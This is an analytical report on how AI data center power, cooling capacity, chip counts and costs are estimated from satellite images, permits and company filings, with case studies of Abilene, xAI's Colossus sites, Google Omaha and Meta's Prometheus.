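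The 147 MW figure probably came from an earlier version of Epoch AI's Abilene page, which gave four buildings 421 MW of IT power, or 105 MW each. The current page uses Crusoe's figure of 103 MW, and Epoch AI's data documentation lists 288 MW of total facility power for two buildings, or 144 MW each. Dividing 147 by 103 gives a peak PUE of 1.43, but this seems to mix two versions of the estimate. Both versions fit Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.4 (105 × 1.4 is about 147, and 103 × 1.4 is about 144), so neither is evidence of how much power Abilene's cooling needs.

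The turbine figure is the least reliable because it assumes that the plant serves only two buildings. That assumption fits Epoch AI's description of the permit application as covering Buildings 1 and 2. If the turbines served all eight buildings, they would supply only 45 MW per building.

Epoch AI considers the 200 MW substation enough for the first two buildings, but by its own figures they could draw 288 MW at peak. The substation could be enough if the buildings ran well below their peak or if the gas turbines supplied the rest.

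The six roughly matching estimates should give less confidence than six independent measurements would. The IT power and the number of GPUs both come from Crusoe. Oracle's 618 MW is exactly six times Crusoe's 103 MW, so Oracle was probably repeating the same design figure. Engineers would also have sized the substations for the planned campus. All of these numbers could agree even if Oracle had installed fewer chips than planned.

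The chillers are better independent evidence because Epoch AI can count those already installed. But the chiller estimate has a wider margin of error, and Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model to fit sites with other power figures. If Abilene was one of those sites, even this check is not fully independent. The agreement is good evidence of what Crusoe designed, but weaker evidence of how much equipment is running.

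### The turbines at Colossus 1

Documents usually appear before construction starts, but at Colossus 1 in Memphis they lagged behind it. xAI began installing gas turbines soon after the project was announced in June 2024, because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. When the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, asked the county for the site's permits that August, the county found none. The center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives this chronology, and the Daily Memphian's *Environmentalists urge health department to take action on xAI* (2024) reported at the time that the turbines were running without an air permit.

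xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. On 9 April the law center published photographs from a chartered flight that showed 35. Their combined capacity was 422 MW, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025). The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. The law center then commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation.

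The county health department approved the 15 turbines on 2 July, and none had a permit before then (Wittenberg 2025, *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*). Around that date, 24 turbines were still on site (Belanger 2025, *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*). By 19 October, FAS could see only 12 in a satellite image.

The news reports and the law center's records show that xAI had no permit for the turbines in April 2025, and that the dispute was about whether it needed one. This contradicts FAS, which writes that the county offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the 35 turbines therefore broke the agreed limit.

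County officials said an exemption let temporary turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. The law center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that xAI had exceeded the limit anyway. xAI said it was complying with all applicable laws. The law center appealed. At the hearing, the health department's lawyers said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told them the temporary turbines needed no permit, according to the Memphis Flyer. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, which left the legal question unsettled.

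Federal rules have since moved towards the law center's position but are still somewhat ambiguous. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) added a category for temporary turbines. The law center reads the rule as confirming that even portable turbines need permits. The law firm Clark Hill points to an exclusion for temporary turbines that count as "nonroad engines" and meet the emission standards for mobile sources, although the current definition doesn't identify turbines as nonroad engines.

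Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that its trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven were mobile and exempt. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge held that they were not exempt as mobile sources and refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the company, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The ruling also weakens the same argument for an exemption in Memphis, but it concerns a different site in a different state.

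Permit applications can understate how much power a site generates. In early 2025, the application for Colossus 1 listed fewer than half of the turbines on site. Epoch AI estimates that the data center had 278 MW of IT power in February, while the grid supplied at most 150 MW. At full load, on-site generation therefore had to supply at least 128 MW, not counting cooling.

Counting the turbines isn't enough to estimate capacity either, because their sizes differ. The original 35 averaged about 12 MW each, while Cleanview puts the remaining 12 at about 16.5 MW each, or 198 MW in total. Total capacity therefore fell by only about half, even though the number of turbines fell by two-thirds.

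The 12 visible turbines show that xAI was within its permit's limit of 15, and FAS takes this as a sign that the company was complying with the permit. But the permit also covers pollution controls, according to the Tri-State Defender, and images from above cannot show whether those are working properly.

### Checking the substations

FAS could also use the Memphis records to test how well it estimated a substation's capacity from an image. In July 2024 MLGW published an annotated satellite picture of Colossus 1 that labelled an existing substation as 8 MW and a future one as 150 MW. FAS saw a third substation in the October 2025 image, about the same size as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it had a similar capacity. MLGW's update supports this inference, because xAI had asked for a second 150 MW and another substation was under construction to provide it.

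FAS notes that the first new substation supplied 142 MW, and concludes that images may not give exact capacities. That is true in general, but the limit on the site's power supply explains this gap more simply. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies MLGW, had approved 150 MW for the whole site. The old substation provided 8 MW, leaving 142 MW for the new one. These figures are the amounts of electricity xAI could buy, and the equipment may be able to carry more.

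MLGW was less certain about timing in the update. It expected to deliver the second 150 MW by December 2025, subject to approval and completion of construction. In September, Epoch AI saw a substation that looked complete but did not appear to be connected. An image from February 2026 had cables running to the building, showing that the connection had gone ahead. The capacity figure came from the utility's notice because it could not be read from the image.

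### Closed records and unknown users

Few places have as many public records available as Memphis. Even within the United States, local governments differ in which permits they put online. Epoch AI says that without permits it is less able to tell how a site will develop, especially before any buildings are under construction.

FAS describes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as less transparent countries, where satellite monitoring is particularly useful, but its results are also harder to check there. At Ajman, a detailed building permit might have settled what the developer meant by "steel structures" and "initial project phase". Where substations in China and the Emirates are indoors, analysts also can't compare them with a utility's figures.

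Even good public records often leave out who uses the computers. An air regulator needs to know who runs the generators, but has little reason to ask whose AI models run on the chips. Cloud companies rent computing to AI developers under contracts that are often secret. Several customers may share a site, so knowing one user may not reveal what share of the site they have. Epoch AI's documentation names a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative".

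The company using a data center can also change without any visible change to the site. Epoch AI saw no major changes at Colossus 1 between February and June 2026, yet in May Anthropic agreed to take over all of the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using the site by 1 June because, according to the announcement, it would get access within the month. According to Cleanview's account of the SpaceX filing, either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

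## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Most of the matching figures for Abilene come from the companies building and using it. An analyst can get a more independent figure by counting the cooling equipment outside a data center and estimating from it how much power the computers inside need.

### Why cooling indicates power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a building with 100 MW of computers running at full load needs equipment that can remove at least 100 MW of heat continuously.

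If an analyst has found all the cooling equipment on a site, its capacity gives an upper limit on the power the computers can use for long. They may use much less, because owners buy spare units so that they can repair one without shutting down, and crews may install chillers before the chips arrive. The limit is still a useful estimate of planned power because cooling equipment is expensive, and a developer has little reason to buy far more than the computers will need.

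### What analysts look for

| Equipment | How it gets rid of heat | What it looks like from above |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigerates the water, then blows outdoor air over hot coils | Container-like box with many small fans in a grid |
| Cooling tower | Lets part of the water evaporate | Rectangular block with a few large fans |
| Dry cooler | Blows outdoor air over coils without evaporating water | Large fans, often in wide arrays |

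Each chiller at Abilene has 24 fans. The dry coolers at Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, are in arrays, some of them 6 by 24. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) calls them "dry cooling air-cooled condensers".

Dry coolers are easy to confuse with cooling towers because both can have large round fans. Mistaking one for the other can cause a large error in the power estimate. Cooling towers evaporate water, which absorbs a lot of heat, so they can usually remove much more heat per fan than dry coolers of the same size.

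### From fans to megawatts

Manufacturers publish the cooling capacity and dimensions of their products. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of products and used regression, which fits a formula to data, to relate capacity to features visible from above. The model's inputs include the type of equipment, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor area of each unit. The formula for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate formula.

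Small errors in measuring a fan's diameter cause larger errors in estimated capacity. A fan 5.5 metres across is about 18 pixels wide in a 30-centimetre image, so an error of one pixel changes the diameter by about 5%. If capacity is proportional to the fan's area, the capacity estimate is then off by about 11%. Counting the fans on a chiller avoids this problem, but only if the image is sharp enough to tell them apart.

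Once the model has given a capacity for each unit, Epoch AI applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. The site's cooling capacity therefore lies between its IT power and its total facility power, so the overhead should be more than 1 but less than the peak PUE.

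SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025 and put their combined capacity at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each. A site with 100 such chillers would have 170 MW of cooling. Dividing by an overhead of 1.1, chosen here only for illustration, gives an IT power of about 155 MW. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 216 MW of total facility power.

The assumed overhead can change the IT power estimate considerably. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 170 MW of cooling could correspond to about 121 to 170 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's methodology does not give a standard value for the overhead.

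Epoch AI gives reasons for its default peak PUEs of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more, and SemiAnalysis has used 1.35 for a typical colocation site (one where a company leases space for its own computers). Hyperscalers tend to have lower ratios. Epoch AI expects the peak ratio to be slightly above the average because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. It also adjusts the default when it has evidence about a site, since sites with air cooling tend to have higher ratios than those with evaporative cooling.

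### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for these towers, or about 30 MW each.

A permit document provides a check. It lists a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, a flow of 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

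144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, a close match for a calculation that started with the size of the fans. But the permit gives a flow of water, and the heat it removes also depends on how much the water cools in the tower. The convention implies a drop of 10°F, or about 5.6°C. If the real drop were half as large, the same flow would remove half as much heat. The comparison therefore supports the model's estimate of the towers' rated capacity, but it doesn't measure the heat coming out of the building.

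The towers are harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures for IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the site at 79 MW when the first building opened in April 2024, 158 MW with the second that November, and 237 MW with the third in June 2026, or 79 MW per building. For a Google site with a peak PUE of 1.2, the formula would give 175 to 210 MW of IT power from 210.5 MW of cooling, more than twice Epoch AI's figure for one building.

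The construction record has the same problem. In July 2024, the second building had three cooling towers. If they were the same size, they could already remove about 90 MW of heat, enough to cool roughly 79 MW of computers. Epoch AI didn't count the building as operational until November, when crews appeared to have just finished the towers.

Epoch AI does not explain the gap. Its power figures for different dates show the same 79 MW steps at Google's sites in Papillion, Council Bluffs and New Albany. This suggests that it uses a standard figure for one of Google's building designs, perhaps based on evidence other than the cooling towers.

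That would explain where the 79 MW comes from, but not why Google would install so much cooling. Some towers may be spares, or Google may have allowed for very hot days or denser computers later. The building could also contain ordinary servers. Epoch AI counts only AI chips in its computing estimates, though it doesn't say that it excludes other servers from IT power. A smaller temperature drop could also explain the gap, but only if it were about 2.5°C or less.

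If all three buildings had seven such towers, an estimate from cooling alone would give Omaha roughly 525 to 630 MW of IT power instead of 237 MW. Omaha is good evidence that the model can estimate a tower's capacity from its fans, but also a warning that an accurate cooling capacity can still give a poor estimate of IT power.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI reports three error ranges, each describing something different. The table applies them to a site where the estimate is 100 MW.

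| Basis of the error range | Reported error | Possible true value |
|---|---|---|
| Product specifications | Up to a factor of 2 either way | 50 to 200 MW |
| Sites with another reference value | Estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference | 85 to 130 MW |
| Further analysis of IT power estimates | Within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time | 71 to 140 MW |

The factor of 2 comes from the range of conditions in which a cooling unit may operate. The same unit can remove more heat on a cold day than on a hot one, and more when the water entering it is warmer. A manufacturer may list several capacities for one product, and an analyst can't tell from a satellite image which conditions the engineers designed for.

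Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it could find the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. At other sites, it compared the model with figures such as an IT power estimate based on the number of chips, which produced the range of 77 to 118%.

That range makes the model look more accurate than an independent test might. According to a note in the methodology, the maximum error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. Using all the available data was sensible, but a model usually fits the cases used to adjust it better than new ones. The reference values can also be wrong, since some are estimates themselves.

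A stronger test would keep the model fixed, estimate the power of new sites, and compare the estimates with figures that companies disclose later. Epoch AI's methodology doesn't describe such a test.

The 80% figure is the most useful guide for someone looking up a single site because it allows for larger errors, though about one estimate in five still falls outside the range. The figure applies to Epoch AI's IT power estimates in general, some of which rely on chip counts, which Epoch AI considers more reliable than cooling. Estimates based only on cooling may therefore have larger errors than the figure suggests.

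### Where the model breaks down

Epoch AI got an implausible estimate of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin by applying the cooling tower formula to air-cooled condensers. The formula is meant for fans that help water evaporate, but the fans on these condensers only blow air over coils.

This mistake was easy to notice because the estimate was absurd. The same confusion at a smaller site, or about only some of the equipment, might produce a believable estimate. Other evidence, such as a permit or a drone photograph that identifies the equipment, is therefore most useful when the estimate looks reasonable.

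Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans to count, so applying the formula to them would give a power estimate near zero. Epoch AI says its model does not currently cover their cooling system.

This exception is significant because Amazon's New Carlisle site alone has an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power. If the buildings there follow the standard design, Epoch AI must have estimated most of that capacity from permits, chips or other evidence.

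The cooling equipment at Colossus 1 is visible, but power estimates based on it still ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. FAS describes this range as in line with the published figure of 300 MW. The agreement is weak evidence for the method, because a range that wide would also have matched a published figure of 220 or 450 MW.

The site was a difficult case because xAI was replacing its cooling system. FAS used an image from 19 October 2025, which shows both chillers and cooling towers. According to Epoch AI, xAI had removed some of the chillers by mid-September and was adding large towers. It was still building around them in October. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers.

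An analyst looking at the October image would have to decide which equipment was working. Counting every unit would overstate the cooling if some chillers were already disconnected, and leaving out the new towers could understate it. FAS doesn't say whether this caused the wide range. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the site from 340 to 268 MW of IT power that autumn, then raised it back to 340 MW in November. Anthropic's later figure of more than 300 MW is consistent with the higher estimate.

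### The dispute over Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026, Musk posted on X that Colossus 2 was operational, calling it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. News sites repeated the claim, including Teslarati, in *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*.

Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the data center was running but did not have enough cooling for 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at full power, "even in winter conditions". 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) quotes both posts and puts the site's cooling capacity at 350 MW.

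According to Epoch AI, a later SpaceX securities filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Blackwell GPUs with approximately 210 MW of "compute power", or 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 550,000 GPUs would need about 1,050 MW, three times the cooling capacity on site. Epoch AI interprets "compute power" as the power of the servers alone, so network equipment would add to the total.

The obvious objection to estimating power from cooling equipment is that chillers and dry coolers release heat into the outdoor air, so they can remove more of it in winter. Epoch AI anticipated this objection in its post, although the part quoted in the article gives no calculation. Epoch AI's published error range allows a rough check. Even if the cooling could handle twice the estimated 350 MW, the limit would be 700 MW, well short of what the GPUs would need.

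The article includes no reply from Musk or xAI. It mentions a response from xAI's chatbot, Grok, that the launch might be phased, but this is neither a company statement nor evidence about the equipment. Musk could have meant the site's planned size, but because he also promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW, the more natural reading is that he was claiming 1 GW of capacity at the time.

The power supply is separate evidence against the claim. According to Cleanview, Colossus 2 still had no utility power in mid-May and got all its electricity from the gas turbines across the state line in Southaven. In a letter to Musk, US congressman Frank Pallone (2026) wrote that Southaven had at least 27 turbines by 6 January, and still gave the number as 27 on 24 March.

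In May, Cleanview counted 59 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW, or 22 MW each on average. At that average, 27 turbines would have supplied about 600 MW. The turbines varied in size, but even if all 27 had been 35 MW units like the seven that SemiAnalysis described in September 2025, they would have supplied only 945 MW. The cooling equipment would have needed some of that electricity too.

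The filing is even stronger evidence, because false statements in it carry legal liability. It lists a second cluster of 110,000 GPUs with 220 MW of compute power, which Epoch AI believes matches what it saw in April. Even if both clusters had been running in January, their servers would have drawn only 430 MW.

| Date | Cooling at Colossus 2 | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW | Not yet operational |
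| 19 October 2025 | Consistent with the first cluster | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | More chillers; first dry-cooler array almost complete | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running; second about half complete | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

The evidence is therefore strongly against Musk's claim for January. Less than a third of the 1.5 GW promised in his April upgrade was in place. Epoch AI's November 2025 projection that the site would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February was also too optimistic.

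The January figures in the table also show why cooling capacity and IT power need to be kept separate. The article's 350 MW is well above the 239 MW Epoch AI now gives for the same week. An unfinished array may account for part of the difference, and xAI was installing cooling for computers that were not yet running.

Colossus 2 also comes close to providing the independent test that the cooling model lacks. In September 2025, before SpaceX disclosed its figures, SemiAnalysis estimated that the chillers could support roughly 110,000 GPUs. The filing gave almost exactly that number. The match is encouraging for cooling-based estimates in general, but it does not test Epoch AI's formula, and SemiAnalysis may have had other information about the chips.

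Epoch AI based its final estimate of IT power for June on figures from the filing. It multiplied at least 830 MW of server power by 1.14 to include the network, which gives 946 MW. Its cooling calculation was about 10% lower, and a calculation based on the turbines gave about 900 MW. Epoch AI used these two estimates to check whether the expansion had happened.

Whether Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt by then depends on whether the figure is for IT power or total facility power. Its IT power was slightly below 1 GW, but its total facility power would have been about 1.3 GW at Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4. By 30 November, Epoch AI listed the site at 1,246 MW of IT power.

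## Estimating chips, computing capacity and cost from power

Two data centers with the same IT power can differ in computing capacity by a factor of eight, depending on their chips. Epoch AI therefore uses another model to estimate the number of chips from megawatts, and then convert the chips to H100-equivalents. When a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI can run the model in reverse to calculate how much power they need.

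### From chips to power and back

When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses this formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by other parts of its server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The factor of 1.14 accounts for power used by equipment outside the servers, mainly network switches. Epoch AI takes this factor from Nvidia's reference design for a large GB200 system.

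For the first cluster at Colossus 2, this turns the 210 MW of server power in SpaceX's filing into the 239 MW of IT power that Epoch AI lists.

More often, Epoch AI has an estimate of the power and needs the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

Chip power is the manufacturer's power rating for the chip alone. Server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips, and it is 1.53 for Nvidia's GB200 servers. Multiplying 1.53 by 1.14 gives 1.74. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 2.44, so the GPUs account for about 41% of total facility power.

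Epoch AI calculates the overhead for Nvidia servers from data sheets and uses a factor of 1.74 for all others. This assumes that Google's and Amazon's servers divide their power in the same way as Nvidia's. The factor varies between servers, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for an older dataset, uses 1.82, based on Nvidia's H100 servers. Using 1.82 instead of 1.74 would lower a chip count by only about 4%, while the choice of chip can change the count far more.

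### One building at Abilene

Epoch AI's earlier estimate for one Abilene building was 105 MW of IT power. Each GPU there has a power rating of 1,200 watts, so the number of GPUs is:

105,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 50,300

The next step needs the performance of each GPU. Nvidia gives 720 petaflops of 8-bit performance for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 10 petaflops each (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip part of a calculation when enough of the numbers are zero. Most AI work doesn't use it, so Epoch AI halves the figure to 5 petaflops. SemiAnalysis and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood also list 1,200 watts and 5 petaflops without sparsity for this GPU.

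Epoch AI then converts the total to H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Dividing by the H100's 8-bit rating without sparsity gives about 2.53 H100e per Blackwell GPU, or 127,000 H100e for the building. That matches Epoch AI's current figure. An older list gives 130,000, probably the same number rounded to two significant figures.

This agreement doesn't test the model, because Epoch AI calculated the 105 MW from the number of GPUs. The 103 MW that Crusoe reported is a slightly better check. It gives about 49,300 GPUs, 2% fewer, which suggests that 1.74 suits the building's design.

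The same conversion works for a mixture of chips. Musk's breakdown for Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100s and H200s, which count as one H100e each, and 30,000 B200s, which count as 2.53 each. The total is 276,000 H100e, the same figure Epoch AI lists. The name "B200" is slightly ambiguous, because Lockwood lists a 1,000-watt version with 4.5 petaflops. If Colossus 1 had that version, its total would be about 268,000 H100e.

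### Guessing which chips a building holds

When Epoch AI has to infer a building's chips from the owner's purchases, it assumes a chip goes into use one quarter after its sale. For a Google data center that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own chips. For a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s.

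The purchases are estimates too. Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to each customer, but it has disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides this among companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against their capital spending. For 2025 it attributes 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. It raised Meta's share from 11% because the lower figure would have meant that the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia fell, which seemed unlikely during an AI building boom. Epoch AI leaves out the ownership figures that come from its own data center estimates here, to avoid circular reasoning.

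Even perfect purchase data would not show which building the chips went to. Google and Amazon both buy many Nvidia GPUs and also make their own chips. Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s by August 2024, according to a media report that Epoch AI cites. If Epoch AI assumes that a Google building holds TPUs when it actually holds some of those GPUs, it could not detect the mistake from the ownership data.

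The assumed one-quarter lag can also be wrong. A building that opens late may get newer chips than its original schedule suggested, or chips that have been sitting in storage.

### How much the choice of chip matters

Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Abilene has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100e. New Carlisle has 26% more power but 20% less computing capacity because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less 8-bit work per watt than the Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at Abilene. If Epoch AI had assumed that New Carlisle used Blackwell GPUs, its estimate would have been about 1.28 million H100e, or 57% too high.

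| Site | Chips | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu, China | Huawei Ascend and Nvidia H20 | 197 MW | 53,000 H100e | 270 |
| New Carlisle, Buildings 1–7 | Amazon Trainium2 | 398 MW | 300,000 H100e | 750 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | Nvidia GB200 | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e | 1,160 |
| Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
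| Google Fort Wayne | Probably Google TPUs | 173 MW | 383,000 H100e | 2,210 |
| Shackelford County (planned) | Future chips | 1,400 MW | 3,623,000 H100e | 2,590 |

The evidence for the chip type at New Carlisle is unusually strong. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. Epoch AI found this figure consistent with its estimate for the first seven buildings.

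The estimates for the newest buildings there are less certain. Buildings 17 and 18 add about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with 750 for the older ones. Epoch AI probably assumed Trainium3 for these two buildings, because the ratio is almost the same for the planned Buildings 19 to 32, where it does assume Trainium3. However, its summary of the site mentions only Trainium2.

Epoch AI sometimes revises its estimate of the chips in a data center while its power estimate stays almost the same. On 6 November 2026, it cut its estimate of the computing capacity of Huawei's Wuhu data center from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, but lowered its power estimate only from 199 to 197 MW. According to *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's automatically generated log of revisions, it had assumed about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. It now assumes about 173,000 chips of four types, almost half of them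 H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

By contrast, Epoch AI raised its estimate of computing capacity for Google's Fort Wayne site without changing its power estimate. In mid-2026 it projected that the site would open on 1 December with 173 MW and about 180,000 H100e. It marked the site as operational on that date, still with 173 MW but now with 383,000 H100e, presumably because it now assumes a newer generation of TPU.

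Nobody can know yet which chips will be installed at sites that are years from completion, so Epoch AI bases its projections for most Stargate sites on the planned power and the trend in chips' energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the Shackelford site will have more than twice as much computing capacity per megawatt as the Abilene site, 20 km away. That projection depends as much on Nvidia's future chips as on construction in Texas.

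### Misreading the specifications

The sparsity adjustment is easy to miss. Nvidia's figure of 10 petaflops for a Blackwell GPU includes sparsity, while the H100's 1.979 does not. Dividing the first by the second would count each Blackwell GPU as 5 H100e, twice the correct figure. Using the figures with sparsity for both chips would give the right ratio.

The name "GB200" can cause another twofold error. Nvidia uses it for a "superchip" with two GPUs and an ordinary processor, so a rack with 72 GPUs contains only 36 GB200s. But Epoch AI finds that when people in the industry mention 50,000 GB200 chips, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

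heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* gives the finished Abilene campus 400,000 GB200 boards, or 800,000 GPUs. That is twice Epoch AI's count, and the power supply makes it implausible. With the usual overheads, 800,000 GPUs would need about 1.67 GW of IT power, whereas the whole campus was planned for about 1.2 GW including cooling.

Power also shows that Epoch AI is right to count each "GB200 processor" at Colossus 2 as a single GPU. SpaceX's figures come to 1.9 kilowatts of server power per processor. One GPU with its share of the server needs about 1.84 kilowatts, and two would need 3.7.

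The H100e unit is based on 8-bit performance, so it also misses some differences between chips. Nvidia gives its GB300 and GB200 racks the same 8-bit rating, so a B300 and a B200 both count as 2.53 H100e. In 4-bit calculations, Nvidia rates the B300 at 15 petaflops and the B200 at 10. Epoch AI chose 8-bit performance because most of the largest training runs use it, but it expects 4-bit formats to be more common when models answer users' questions. One site could therefore do that work 50% faster than another with the same H100e.

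H100e is also a theoretical maximum, since even busy chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A site's total doesn't show the size of any one training run either, because several companies may share the computers. Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor.

### The correction at Meta's Prometheus

In September 2025 a Meta vice-president said the company had emptied five working data centers to install 129,000 H100s (Oladimeji, 2025, *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*). Epoch AI assumed these were five Meta buildings in New Albany, Ohio, and included them in its estimate for Prometheus. It also included the first of the large weatherproof tents that Meta was using there as data halls.

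On 10 April 2026 Epoch AI removed all six, after an industry expert familiar with the project said that the H100s were not in those five buildings and that the first tent was not for AI. The correction, recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, lowered the site's projected final capacity from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e. The 129,000 H100s would account for roughly two-thirds of the reduction.

The mistake was about which computers were inside the five buildings, so satellite images could not have revealed it. The buildings were real data centers, and Meta owned them. Sharper images would have shown the same cooling equipment and generators, and a permit for the generators would have matched what was there.

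Thermal images wouldn't have helped either, because servers running Facebook also give off heat. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes an infrared drone video from August 2026 in which the roof vents of four tents were bright and those of two others were not. Epoch AI concluded from this that four tents were operational, which seems reasonable. But a similar video of the five older buildings would have shown data centers in full operation, and might have made Epoch AI more confident in the wrong answer.

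The correction depended on someone with inside knowledge, whom Epoch AI doesn't name, so outsiders can't check it. Similar mistakes may exist at other sites where no such person has come forward. These mistakes are most likely at companies like Meta and Google, which run huge numbers of ordinary servers alongside their AI chips.

### How the errors combine

Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time for sites that set a size record, and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites. It has done more research on the record-setting sites, and more information about them is public.

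The factor of 1.5 is plausible. Estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, and combining that error with a chip efficiency error of about 1.25 would give 1.5 overall if the two are independent. The revisions at Wuhu and Fort Wayne were larger, at factors of about 1.8 and 2.1. They show that the chip guess alone can push an estimate outside the 80% range, though two conspicuous cases can't refute the range itself.

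Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a site has 100 MW of Blackwell GPUs, or about 121,000 H100e. If the site really has 71 MW of Trainium2 chips, the true figure is about 53,000 H100e, less than half the estimate. Errors in power and chip type can also cancel, for example if the power estimate is too low and the assumed chip is more efficient than the real one.

Projections can change even more. On 2 December 2026, Epoch AI raised the projected power of Google's Cedar Rapids site from 261 to 582 MW, a factor of 2.2. It raised the projected computing capacity from 670,000 to 2.48 million H100e, a factor of 3.7, so it must also have assumed more efficient chips.

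Where a company has disclosed its chips, the computing estimate doesn't depend on power and can be more accurate than the power estimate. Totals across many sites are also more reliable, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. But errors from a shared assumption don't cancel out. If Epoch AI has the wrong overhead for TPU servers, or the wrong generation of TPU, most of its Google estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

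### The cost model

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a data center by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and network equipment and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility connections. The result is the capital needed to bring the site into operation. The owner may have borrowed much of it and may not repay the loans for years.

Epoch AI has hardly changed its cost estimate since it launched the hub in November 2025. It originally gave the cost as $44 billion per gigawatt of *server* power. Dividing by 1.14 converts this to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which accounts for most of the apparent 14% fall.

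The model uses the same cost per megawatt for every site. The estimates of $31.2 billion for Abilene, $39.3 billion for New Carlisle and $6.4 billion for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia all work out to about $38 million per megawatt. Ranking sites by estimated cost therefore gives the same order as ranking them by power. When Epoch AI changed its assumption about the chips at Wuhu, the site's projected computing capacity fell by almost a third, but its projected cost fell only from $17.3 billion to $17.2 billion, in proportion to the small change in projected power.

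Epoch AI uses one price because the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time, and IT hardware makes up about two-thirds of the total cost. This is reasonable for estimating what a typical gigawatt costs, but it can't show whether one company builds more cheaply than another because it leaves out differences in chip prices, wages and taxes. For instance, Amazon presumably pays less for chips it designs itself than Oracle pays for Nvidia's.

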